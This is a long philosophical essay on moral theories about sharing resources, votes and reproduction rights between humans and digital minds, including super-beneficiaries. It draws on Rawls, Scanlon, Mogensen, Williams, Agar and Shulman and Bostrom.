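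Digital minds might have the same rights as humans. Nozick based rights on each person having a separate life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* observes that most animals also have separate existences, and asks whether they have rights too. If separateness is enough for rights, a digital mind could own its hardware, and humans could not rightfully take it back even if they needed it to survive.

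### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls had likewise objected that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. But he drew a different conclusion about property. He proposed that we instead look for principles people would choose if they did not know their position in society. He argued that they would allow inequalities in income and wealth only if these benefited the worst off.

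Rawls compared people's shares of what he called primary goods, such as income, liberties and opportunities, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. On this measure, a super-beneficiary has no claim to a larger income just because it would get more bliss from the money. Rawls therefore has a good answer to the single-mind case.

The many-minds case is more difficult for him. Suppose one human has an income of 100 and needs 50 to survive, while 999 digital minds have an income of 10 each and need only 5. Sharing everything equally would give everyone 10.09, which would raise the lowest income but kill the human.

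A follower of Rawls could avoid this result by taking people's different needs into account. Rawls himself set the problem aside by assuming that every citizen's needs fall within a normal range. That assumption would not hold in a society of humans and digital minds.

### Comparing complaints one by one

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism turns the separateness of persons into a method for choosing rules. It holds that morality consists of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. According to Smith, in *A Contractualist Moral Philosophy*, Scanlon thought that if only individual well-being counts morally, it seems to follow that we should maximise its sum. Scanlon rejected the premise that only well-being counts, and held that a person can reasonably reject a rule that would cause them serious hardship if the alternatives would not.

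People's interests still matter on this view. Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* explains that they matter because they give individuals grounds to accept or reject a rule, not because they contribute to the value of an outcome. Contractualists also differ from contractarians, who seek the best bargain for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contractualist pursues his interests in a way he can justify to others who have interests of their own. Someone's complaint therefore can't be ignored just because they have little bargaining power.

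In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

The same reasoning protects a human from many small claims. If some electricity could either keep a human alive or make the afternoon slightly more pleasant for a billion digital minds, the human should get it, and no digital mind could reasonably object.

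This protection disappears if each digital mind has a lot to lose. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. If nobody has another source of energy, the human stands to lose a month of life and each digital mind a year. Each digital mind then has a stronger complaint than the human, so the digital minds win even if we don't add their complaints together. If the stakes were equal, Scanlon would let the larger number break the tie, which would still favor the digital minds.

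Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind that could live for a very long time but faces early deletion may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend its life. It would lose a great deal by being deleted, and it could object that others get to live out long lives.

A single digital mind with an enormous claim may be an even greater difficulty for contractualists. Suppose it would gain a million units of welfare from resources that eight billion humans need, and that each human would lose 50 units by giving them up. The humans' losses add up to 400 billion units, so a utilitarian would let them keep the resources. But the contractualist rule that stops digital minds from combining their small claims also stops humans from combining theirs. If contractualists measured complaints by the amount of welfare at stake, they would have to compare the digital mind with each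 human separately, and its complaint would be stronger than any human's.

Contractualists can deny that greater gains create a stronger claim by measuring complaints by hardship. A mind already very well off suffers no hardship when it misses out on further bliss, but a human who loses the means to live does. Mathers similarly suggests that super-beneficiaries are unlikely to face death or significant suffering if humans keep their resources. This seems the best reply for a contractualist, but it does not apply to a digital mind in agony or one about to lose its power supply.

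Contractualists may also owe more to digital minds than Shulman and Bostrom suppose. Shulman and Bostrom write that deontological theories often treat giving away our own possessions as going beyond duty. Mathers is wary of this claim because philosophers generally count contractualism as deontological, and at least one has argued that it is as demanding as utilitarianism. In *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, Ashford (2003) argues that in the current state of the world, contractualist duties to help people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. She adds that a plausible form of utilitarianism would be much less demanding in a different world, while contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any world we could realistically bring about.

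Hills (2010), in *Utilitarianism, contractualism and demandingness*, argues that utilitarianism is the more demanding theory because it gives us very strict duties to wild animals. But contractualism may not limit our duties to digital minds in the same way. A contractualist might exclude deer from the agreement because nobody can justify a rule to a deer, but a digital mind that can reason could ask for a justification and reject it.

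### Respect for autonomy

Some moral claims seem to have little to do with welfare. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that a being could have moral standing because it is autonomous, even if its life cannot go better or worse for it. He imagines an agent called Artemis, who might be a robot. She decides what to do by reflecting on her reasons, she is reasonably good at judging what is worth doing, and she knows enough about the world to act on her judgments. Nobody has manipulated her values in a way that would make her choices no longer her own. Mogensen thinks that these conditions are enough to make her autonomous. His argument then has four main steps:

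1. Only a being that can have emotions, moods, pains or similar states can have welfare.
2. Artemis can satisfy the conditions for autonomy without having any such states.
3. We owe autonomous agents a kind of respect that does not depend on their welfare.
4. Therefore we can wrong Artemis even though we cannot benefit or harm her.

Mogensen supports step 1 with the idea that whatever is good for someone must resonate with them. Not everyone accepts this. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for whoever has it, regardless of how they feel about it, may think that Artemis has welfare.

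For step 3, Mogensen relies on cases in which we wrong people without making them worse off. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes someone who hacks into his accounts and secretly improves his investments. He would end up richer, but most people would think the hacker had wronged him by interfering with his control over his own life. It would also be wrong to slip undetectable bits of meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she is vegan for the sake of animals and thinks the diet is worse for her. The duty to respect her choice therefore doesn't come from a duty to protect her interests.

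Mogensen also considers the philosopher David Chalmers's "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. If only beings with feelings mattered, we could kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a huckleberry. Chalmers finds this monstrous, and Mogensen is inclined to agree. Mogensen adds that killing a person seems about equally wrong whether they are young or old, happy or depressed, except perhaps in extreme cases. The wrongness therefore does not seem to depend on how much welfare the victim loses.

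If he is right, some claims are not proportional to welfare. Killing a digital mind with a thousand times our welfare would be no worse than killing a human, and we could not justify killing a human by pointing to the bliss a digital mind would gain. This reasoning applies whether there is one utility monster or many. But it also implies that digital minds that feel nothing have claims, even though a utilitarian would give them no resources. Deleting a million autonomous but emotionless minds to make room for humans could be a serious wrong.

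Mogensen thinks that claims to help, by contrast, depend heavily on whether someone's welfare is at stake. A person who asks us for money for food or medicine has a claim on us, but a person who asks for money to give to their church does not, even if they care more about the church than about eating. An emotionless digital mind that wants electricity to prove theorems would therefore have no comparable claim to it. A digital mind with feelings might have one, and Mogensen's argument allows that claim to grow with the welfare at stake. Respect for autonomy could stop anyone from sacrificing humans but still leave humans at a disadvantage when a government decides whom to help.

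Killing is also harder to distinguish from refusing to help when the victim runs on a computer. If an operator stops paying for the server that runs Artemis, we could describe this as killing her, which may violate her autonomy, or as ending a subsidy, in which case she may have no complaint.

Mogensen is unsure which AI systems could be autonomous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he is inclined to think autonomy requires consciousness, because conscious experience seems to be what makes our beliefs about the world rational. He also wonders whether training an AI system to have certain values is a form of manipulation that would prevent it from being autonomous, or whether it is like parents passing on their values to their children.

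### Equal payments to a growing population

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people who reject utilitarianism still face the problem, because widely accepted norms about welfare payments, voting and reproduction also conflict with human interests. One of their examples is a tax-funded basic income, paid equally to everyone to offset the unemployment that AI causes. Each payment would shrink as digital minds multiply.

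The following numbers are the writer's own. Suppose a country has 10 million humans and spends $200 billion a year on a basic income. A human needs $10,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs $100. At first there are 10,000 digital minds, but their number doubles every three months.

| Time | Digital minds | Equal payment per person | Cost of subsistence for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | about $19,980 | about $100 billion |
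| 2.5 years | about 10 million | about $9,880 | about $101 billion |
| 3.75 years | about 328 million | about $590 | about $133 billion |
| 4.25 years | about 1.3 billion | about $150 | about $231 billion |

After two and a half years, the equal payment is too small to keep a human alive, though it is still almost a hundred times what a digital mind needs.

The budget might grow too, since digital minds can work and pay taxes. An equal payment shrinks only if each new mind brings in less tax than it receives. But if competition between digital workers has pushed their wages down to what they need to survive, they have nothing left to tax. The government would then have to tax the owners of land, energy and hardware, and those resources do not double every three months.

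A government could instead distribute the money by how much benefit it would produce. Since $100 buys a year of life for a digital mind but less than four days for a human, a government trying to buy the most life would pay the digital minds first. After four and a half years, there would be about 2.6 billion of them, enough to use up the whole budget. Shulman and Bostrom's own comparison is more extreme, with a year for a digital mind against a day for a human.

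They describe this as rationing on "an equal-benefits basis", but the phrase could also mean that everyone should receive the same benefit. Humans would then get more money, because a year of life costs $10,000 for a human and $100 for a digital mind.

Mathers defends such unequal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair. A government could similarly pay humans more because they need more, without treating digital minds as less important. Shulman and Bostrom also note that most people find it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

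Mathers's reply answers the charge of discrimination well, but the budget is still limited. In the example, paying everyone according to need keeps everyone alive until there are a billion digital minds, which takes a little over four years instead of two and a half. After that, the government has to let some people die, find more money or stop the population from growing.

### Votes and limits on copying

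Equal votes would cause trouble at about the same time, because after two and a half years digital minds are a majority in this country and could control the government. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this includes control over welfare payments and the property system. Nozick would deny that a majority may vote away anyone's property, but humans would still depend on digital voters to respect that limit.

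Restricting the number of digital minds would avoid both problems, but we would normally regard restricting human reproduction as a violation of reproductive liberty. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans with the same abilities. They think societies would probably limit reproduction if people could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. The government might issue a fixed number of permits or require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. If a digital mind's needs cost $100 a year, a bond covering fifty years would be $5,000, and a company creating a million digital minds would have to set aside $5 billion.

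Similarly, if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, we would not let elections depend on who could afford the most copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person might have to share their voting power with their copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

This arrangement seems fairest for exact duplicates, since each one would remember choosing to share the vote. It works less well for new minds designed by a company. The company has no vote to share, so its creations would have no vote unless the government gave them one. Bonds and permits avoid this problem, but they only affect minds that do not yet exist.

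Any such rule has to be compatible with treating digital minds fairly. Shulman and Bostrom adopt two principles that Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2014. Both apply to two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if the beings differ only in the material that implements them, they have the same moral status.
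- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

Under these principles, a perfect digital copy of a human brain, with the same experiences, matters as much as the original, even if it runs on silicon and was made in a factory. But the principles leave room for special rules about copying, because the ability to copy oneself in seconds is a difference in functionality. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that we must be careful in applying the principles to digital minds that are not exact duplicates of a human mind.

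Mathers objects that the first principle has a misleading name. Some philosophers hold that only biological neurons can produce consciousness. They could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests, because of what those minds are made of. The principle protects only digital minds that are conscious in the same way as the beings we compare them with.

### Loyalty to humans

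We could also protect humans by favouring them simply because they are human. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They allow that we may have different duties to minds built very differently from ours, just as we have different duties to different animals. But this doesn't justify treating a digital copy of a human mind worse than a human, or discounting the needs of a digital mind because it differs from us in ways that make those needs more important.

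Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams claimed only that human beings matter more to us. He did not think they were more important from the point of view of the universe, because he did not believe the universe had one. On his view, the fact that someone is human can be a reason to help them without any deeper reason. People who favour rational or sentient beings are in the same position, since rationality and sentience are also qualities that matter to us.

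The university course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* object that being human may not be the only thing we care about, since we might do less to rescue a human from a burning building if we learned that the person was in a permanent vegetative state. The notes also question whether critics of Williams need a cosmic point of view. They could start from the judgment that suffering is bad, just as Williams started from the judgment that humans matter. A utilitarian could likewise start from the judgment that a digital mind's pleasure is good.

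Williams tested his view on a story about aliens who are wiser and better than we are. The aliens conclude that the world would improve if they removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or removed us. Williams thought the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?", which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes. He compared resisting the aliens to defending one's ethnic or cultural identity against a group that wants to dominate or absorb it.

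The philosopher Peter Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right. As Grau reports, Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see removing our species as the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but he thought we should accept the verdict if that were the case. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu suggested that humans could justify resistance by appealing to self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

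Singer's condition is narrower than the utilitarian argument for digital super-beneficiaries. He imagines removing humanity to prevent injustice and misery, whereas that argument would have us give up our resources to make an already contented digital mind happier. Someone could therefore agree with Singer about the aliens but refuse the digital mind. Singer himself is a utilitarian who counts pleasure as well as pain, so he would need a further reason to refuse.

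Williams knew that loyalty to one's own kind can sound like racism, but he replied that the two have usually worked differently. Racists tend either to discriminate without giving reasons or to offer false ones, such as claims about intelligence. People who favour humans do so openly and do not usually offer further reasons. Savulescu answers that this is an accident of history, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau thinks Savulescu misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. That may be a fair reading of Williams, but it does not settle whether an openly held prejudice is better than a disguised one. Williams himself accepted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

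Williams also argued that oppressed human groups "come of age" when they speak for themselves and demand their freedom, which he thought other animals will never do. On his view, the only question about animals is how we should treat them. Digital minds could speak for themselves, argue with us and ask why we should come first. Favouring humans over them would then resemble racism more closely than favouring humans over animals does.

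It's also unclear who counts as human. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care very much, and he concludes that species membership is not what matters to us. Grau thinks instead that we would still regard the silicon people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on genetics or chemistry. If he is right, loyalty to humanity might extend to digital copies of human minds, and perhaps to other digital minds that lived among us for long enough. They could then also have a claim to the resources that this loyalty was supposed to reserve for us.

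Loyalty has the advantage that it permits people to put their own community first however much an outsider would gain and however many outsiders there are. But digital minds could have the same kind of loyalty to each other, and they would then have as much reason to keep resources from us as we have to keep them from digital minds. A government that represents both humans and digital minds could not settle a dispute between them by appealing to either side's loyalty.

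## Declining to create super-beneficiaries

Humans and digital minds cannot compete for resources if nobody creates the digital minds. Someone who opposes creating them can accept that super-beneficiaries would have a claim to most of what we own, and need only deny that we must create them.

### Agar's argument

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends this position. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar 2012) argues that biological or cybernetic technology could produce "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours. In Shulman and Bostrom's terms, they would be super-patients. Agar points out that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more. Reasoning ability could rise far beyond the human range, so he thinks beings with that ability would probably have a higher status still.

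Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as morality requires. He worries about what morality would then require:

1. Morality sometimes permits sacrificing a few people to prevent a catastrophe, such as a few nuclear workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town.
2. It does not permit sacrificing people just to gain something, such as a new medical treatment, though it does permit sacrificing animals for this.
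3. The best explanation is that people have the highest moral status of anyone involved.
4. Humans would lose that position if post-persons existed, so post-persons could permissibly sacrifice us for their own benefit.
5. Humans would probably not get enough in return. Doctors do not give expensive Parkinson's treatments to the monkeys that suffered in the research while human patients are still waiting.
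6. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so we should not risk creating them.

Agar calls post-persons "morally needy". Humans could object to the decision to create beings with such needs, even though they would have no legitimate complaint when post-persons later justifiably sacrificed them.

Step 3 is the weakest. Agar considers another explanation, that people have this protection because they can reason about what to do. Humans would keep that ability however far others surpassed them. He prefers the explanation based on status because we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys. But carrots and monkeys lack that kind of reasoning, so these examples fit both explanations equally well.

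The argument also applies only partly to super-beneficiaries. If a digital mind has the same status as a human and simply gains more from resources, no one has a higher status than humans. Humans could keep their protection against being sacrificed and still lose every competition for public money or electricity.

Agar's earlier book *Humanity's End* (2010) deals with this possibility more directly. According to *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), a blog post about the book, Agar asks how enhanced beings with respectable moral theories would treat us. If they saw morality as a bargain for mutual advantage, they might reward us only for our usefulness, as we reward guide dogs. If they were utilitarians, they might use the matter in our bodies to run uploaded minds. Agar admits this may be fanciful, but he thinks the possibility is enough to justify restricting radical enhancement.

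The book also offers a reason specific to humans, which *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), another post about the book, reconstructs. Members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Humans should promote what humans value, so they should not create beings whose lives may lack what humans value. This argument does not show that the new beings' lives would be worse from every point of view, and those beings could correctly value their own way of living.

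### Can the harm be outweighed?

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. He first objects to the comparison with monkeys in step 5. People often mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, so the right comparison is with how animals would fare if people always treated them as morality requires. If morality required people to compensate animals fully for any harm, animals might be no worse off for our existence.

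Douglas also argues that a harm can be outweighed even if nobody compensates the victims. He imagines a world with all of today's animals but no people. A God-like observer must decide whether to create people, who will make the other animals' lives worse but will often have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not clear that creating them would be wrong. If their lives could justify the harm to animals, the lives of post-persons might justify the harm to us.

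Humans are the newcomers in Douglas's example and the existing population in Agar's. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons. Anyone who approves of creating humans but not post-persons needs a reason other than our being human. Agar's species-relativism allows humans to favour their own species, but it gives an impartial observer no reason to agree with them.

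### Making people happy and making happy people

Agar asserts that we have no duty to create post-persons. Narveson's slogan about making people happy, not making happy people, supports this claim. *It's good to create happy people* rejects the person-affecting view but describes the intuition behind it, which is that helping an old lady across the street makes her better off, whereas creating a new person does not make them better off because they would not otherwise have existed.

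The table shows what several views imply about creating a digital mind when it costs existing people nothing.

| View | A very happy digital mind | A very miserable digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Strong reason to create it | Strong reason not to |
| Strict person-affecting | No reason either way | No reason either way |
| Weak person-affecting | Some reason to create it | Some reason not to |
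| Asymmetric | No reason to create it | Strong reason not to |
| Asymmetric, with offsetting | Reason to create it if it offsets bad lives | Strong reason not to |

On the strict view, which counts only existing people, we have no reason to avoid creating a mind in agony either, because that mind would not otherwise have existed and so is not worse off. The Center for Reducing Suffering shows how implausible this is by reversing Narveson's slogan. Few people would say they oppose making people miserable but do not oppose making miserable people. Narveson himself agrees that we should not create miserable beings.

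On a weak view, existing people's interests get extra weight, but new lives still count. This extra weight may not protect humans for long. Suppose some resources would give either an existing human 1 unit of welfare or new digital minds 1,000 units. If we count the human's welfare ten times over, the new minds still have the stronger claim, by 1,000 to 10. The human would need a weight of more than 1,000 to keep the resources.

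Asymmetric views are the most attractive for someone who wants to decline to create super-beneficiaries. On these views, we have a strong reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Bykvist and Campbell (*Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, 2025) observe that this position is popular among non-utilitarians but surprisingly hard to defend. If misery counts against creating someone, we would naturally expect happiness to count in favour.

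In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) responds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares creating people with making promises. If I promise to lend you my car, I have a reason to lend it. That doesn't give me a reason to make more promises just so I can keep them, but I do have a reason not to make a promise I can't keep. Similarly, we should make people's lives go well if we create them, and we should not create people whose lives cannot go well.

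The comparison fits Agar's position. Creating a super-beneficiary would be like making an extremely demanding promise, which we have good reason not to make because we would then have to keep it.

Another defence of declining is that an act is wrong only if someone could complain about it, a principle that many philosophers find compelling, according to Pummer in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. Nobody can complain about never having existed, but a tortured digital mind could complain that we created it. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing, even though a happy life is not better for them.

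These views have difficulty with risk. Suppose a developer plans to create a million digital minds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a life in agony and otherwise a life of bliss. We should expect about one of them to live in agony. If the happy lives give us no reason to go ahead, that one expected victim may be enough to make the whole project wrong. The same reasoning may also imply that having children is wrong, since any child might have a terrible life. Defenders therefore have to say that happiness can justify taking a risk, even if it gives us no reason to create anyone.

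Shulman and Bostrom describe another asymmetric view, on which we must keep the total welfare of future beings above zero but need not raise it further. If we expect the future to contain lives whose welfare totals −1,000 units, and nobody can prevent them, we have a strong reason to create happy minds whose welfare totals at least 1,000 units. Creating super-beneficiaries could achieve this with the fewest resources, so someone who holds this view might have to create them.

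A person-affecting view also gives no reason against turning an existing person into a super-beneficiary. Douglas notes that people who became post-persons might benefit from the change, provided they remained the same people. The same could be true of a human who became a digital mind, if people can survive such a change.

### Climate change and future people

Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. If limiting it burdened people alive today, we might even have a moral reason not to limit it.

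As Pummer explains, a climate policy affects who will be born, because it changes when and how people conceive children. Someone born in 2150 after decades of careless pollution could not have had a better life under a careful policy, because they would not have been born. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the careless policy has not made things worse for them, however poor their life is.

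The strict view leaves the same gap in protecting humans from super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it presumably gives us no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries if the humans they would harm belong to a future generation whose membership depends on our choice. A project that impoverished humans two centuries from now could therefore be permissible, even if it would be wrong to do the same to people alive today.

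Mathers makes two replies to the climate objection. The first is that acting on climate change could improve the lives of people who will exist whether or not we act. Mathers does not put much weight on this, because a climate policy that prevented harm would still be good even if it changed the identity of everyone born later. The more serious reply is that adding happy people can be neutral even if the strict view, that an act is good only if it makes someone better off, is false. The two claims are separate, so Shulman and Bostrom cannot refute the neutrality of adding happy people just by refuting the strict view.

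For example, we could hold that it matters how well future people live but not how many there are. If eight billion people will live in 2150 whatever we do, we should choose the policy under which they live well. Adding another billion happy people would still be neutral. Frick similarly looks for a view between strict person-affecting views and total utilitarianism.

Mathers is right that the two claims are separate, but this middle position may protect humans less than it seems. Suppose a society can support eight billion individuals in the next century and must choose between eight billion humans and eight billion far happier digital minds. If we should prefer the happier population when the numbers are equal, we should choose the digital minds. Our reason for refusing to add super-beneficiaries to the population would not justify refusing to let them replace humans who do not yet exist.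 A defender of humans would need another reason, such as people's right to have human children.

### Hong's three populations

It might seem that if adding happy people is neutral, a population with them must be exactly as good as one without them. Hong shows why a strong person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, cannot say this about his replacement of humans with super-beneficiaries. He compares three populations:

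- P contains only humans.
- Q is the same except that ten digital minds replace one of the humans. One of the digital minds is called Super Siri.
- Q+ is the same as Q except that Super Siri has 100 times as much welfare.

Q+ is better than Q, because Super Siri gains and nobody loses. If Q were as good as P, Q+ would have to be better than P. But nobody is better off in Q+ than in P, because the remaining humans are equally well off in both and Super Siri does not exist in P. So P and Q cannot be equally good. The view also gives no basis for calling either one better, so Hong concludes that they are incomparable.

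He concludes more broadly that any two populations with different members must be incomparable. The alternative of comparing populations by how well their shared members live can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann has 2 units of welfare and Ben has 1 in the first population, Ben has 2 and Cal has 1 in the second, and Cal has 2 and Ann has 1 in the third. The second population is then better than the first because Ben gains, the third is better than the second because Cal gains, and the first is better than the third because Ann gains.

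Widespread incomparability avoids the circle, but it weakens the case against super-beneficiaries. A world in which they exist and humans are poor has different members from a world without them, so on this view it is not worse. Someone who wants to forbid creating them therefore cannot just compare outcomes, and must appeal to a duty not to harm existing people or to those people's complaints.

### What refusing would forfeit

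Shulman and Bostrom write that, on many views in which good new lives make the world better, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe, because it would drastically reduce the value of the future. If the same resources could produce 1,000 times as much welfare in digital minds as in humans, a future reserved for humans would contain only 0.1% of the possible welfare. On a total utilitarian view, this would be almost as great a loss of future welfare as human extinction.

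Many people already seem to accept part of this reasoning. They may think it would be a terrible loss if humanity ended peacefully with the present generation, even if everyone alive today would be just as happy without children. One explanation for this view is that good future lives are worth creating, and we would then need a reason to count only human lives. If new lives count at all, it is hard to see how a limited loss to the present generation could outweigh wonderful lives for trillions of new minds.

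Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan can reply that extinction usually kills people, whereas refusing to create super-beneficiaries deprives nobody. They can also say that a peaceful end to humanity would be sad because our projects and cultures would have no heirs, not because possible people would miss out on life. This answer is coherent, but anyone who gives it must accept that the happiness of flourishing minds does not make a universe full of them better than an empty one.

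Agar's appeal to precaution doesn't settle the disagreement. He thinks even a moderate probability of a very bad outcome can justify avoiding an action, as with climate change. But *The Species-Relativist Argument* reports the philosopher Neil Manson's point that a precautionary principle is only a template until we specify which harms count, how strong the evidence must be and what remedy to adopt. Precaution is a reason not to create the minds if the harm is the loss of human priority, but a reason to keep the option of creating them if the harm is the loss of nearly all future welfare.

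Refusal is also harder to justify if we could create the minds and still provide well for humans, as Shulman and Bostrom propose.

### Disutility monsters

The philosophers Saad and Bradley describe a "disutility monster", a digital system whose suffering is so severe that it matters more than all other suffering in our world. They think such a system might exist only briefly. The range of possible minds is vast, and we have little reason to think the kinds of suffering we know are the worst possible.

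Chappell's Negative Utility Monster is already suffering and needs our help, but we can avoid the problem of a disutility monster by never creating one. People with very different moral theories can agree that we shouldn't. A utilitarian wants to avoid the loss of welfare. A prioritarian gives extra weight to someone so badly off, and on an asymmetric view a terrible life counts against creating someone even though a good life does not count in favour. Saad and Bradley argue that deontologists and contractualists should also accept that suffering is bad and that we have reason to prevent it.

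The case for creating a very happy mind requires more assumptions than the case against creating a disutility monster. We have to think that new happiness is worth creating, and we may also have to accept that others should give up resources for the happy mind. Nobody has to give up food or property to prevent a disutility monster from existing, though we might lose the benefits of the system that would have suffered. If those benefits were large enough, a total utilitarian might accept the suffering, while others would not. Shulman and Bostrom note that defenders of asymmetric views should accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating digital minds with enormous negative welfare.

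A person can therefore support a strict ban on creating disutility monsters without supporting one on creating super-beneficiaries. Someone could also oppose creating either, but for different reasons, objecting to disutility monsters because they would suffer and to super-beneficiaries because of the claims they would have on humans.

### Minds that exist anyway

A policy of declining to create super-beneficiaries is hard to follow if developers don't know when they are creating them. They could accidentally create a super-beneficiary or a disutility monster by building a useful system without realising that it has experiences. Saad and Bradley warn that we could fail to recognise whether a digital system is conscious or, if it is, what it feels.

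A digital mind can become a super-beneficiary without anyone changing it. Suppose one is as happy as a human and costs the same to support, $30,000 a year. If cheaper hardware and electricity later reduce its cost to $300, it will produce 100 times as much welfare per dollar as the human. To rule this out, we would have to decline to create digital minds that might become cheap to run, as well as those that are super-beneficiaries from the start.

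A policy of not creating the minds also gives us no guidance on how to treat them if they do exist. Narveson's slogan would then apply to them too, even if creating them was wrong. Humans could still blame the creators, as Agar says, but the minds would have done nothing wrong, and blaming their creators would not reduce their needs.

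## Dividing resources so that both sides do well

Humans and digital minds might both do well if neither side insists on having everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Policy A gives 100% of resources to humans.
- Policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: (A) humans get everything, (B) super-beneficiaries get everything, or (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the value of the super-beneficiaries' share is roughly proportional to its size, so C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be more than 90% as good as A for ordinary humans, because an economy of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than ours.

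They think we should therefore try to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. Doing so would hedge against moral error and give some weight to each of the moral views that people hold. They also give two strategic reasons, which are that both sides may expect to do better from a bargain than from a contest, and that a compromise may be more realistic.

Suppose the utilitarians and the humans are about to fight over whether the world gets A or B, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect to get half of what it wants by fighting. Under C, the utilitarians would get 99.99% of what they want and the humans 90%. Fighting would be better for the humans only if their chance of winning were above 90%, and in that case they could demand a larger share instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) uses similar reasoning to argue for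 stronger institutions that help people with different values compromise.

### Is 0.01% enough for humans?

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach 90%. Mathers assumes they mean that further resources make little difference to people who already live extremely well.

Whether this gives 90% depends on how quickly the benefits diminish and how rich humans would be under policy A. Let W be each human's wealth under A, as a multiple of what a human needs to survive. Under C, each human would have W/10,000. The calculations that follow are the writer's own.

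If welfare is ln(wealth), the ratio of welfare under C to welfare under A is

ln(W/10,000)/ln(W) = 1 − 4/log₁₀(W)

This reaches 90% only when W is at least 10⁴⁰. But if welfare is 1 − 1/wealth, which levels off toward 1, W only has to be about 10⁵, because each human would then have ten times subsistence under C and a welfare of 0.9.

| W | Human wealth under C | C compared with A, if welfare is ln(wealth) | C compared with A, if welfare is 1 − 1/wealth |
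|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10⁵ | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 60% | over 99.99% |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 80% | almost 100% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁶ | 90% | almost 100% |

Energy gives a rough idea of how large W might be. Shulman's figure of about a million watts of captured sunlight per person is 10,000 times what a human body uses. Under policy C, each person would get 100 watts, enough to run a body but not to heat a home or grow food. C would therefore be very bad for humans if all the resources came from Earth.

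The Sun's whole output would give each of eight billion people about 5 × 10¹⁴ times the energy their body uses. C would then be about 73% as good as A if human welfare grows logarithmically, and almost exactly as good if it levels off. With the output of a hundred billion Suns, roughly a galaxy's worth, the 73% would rise only to 84%. The 90% claim is therefore plausible if human welfare levels off, but not if it grows logarithmically.

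Bostrom once gave a reason to doubt that human well-being levels off. As Mathers notes, he suggested in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a technologically advanced society might invent new and expensive ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being. Mathers does not call this a contradiction, because Bostrom said only that this might happen, and the 90% claim is also tentative.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay on how people with different values might share the future, gives examples of selfish desires that need not level off as people get more resources. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies just to own them. Others might want a larger work of art than their rival's, whatever its size. If a person's welfare is proportional to their wealth, C is only 0.01% as good for them as A.

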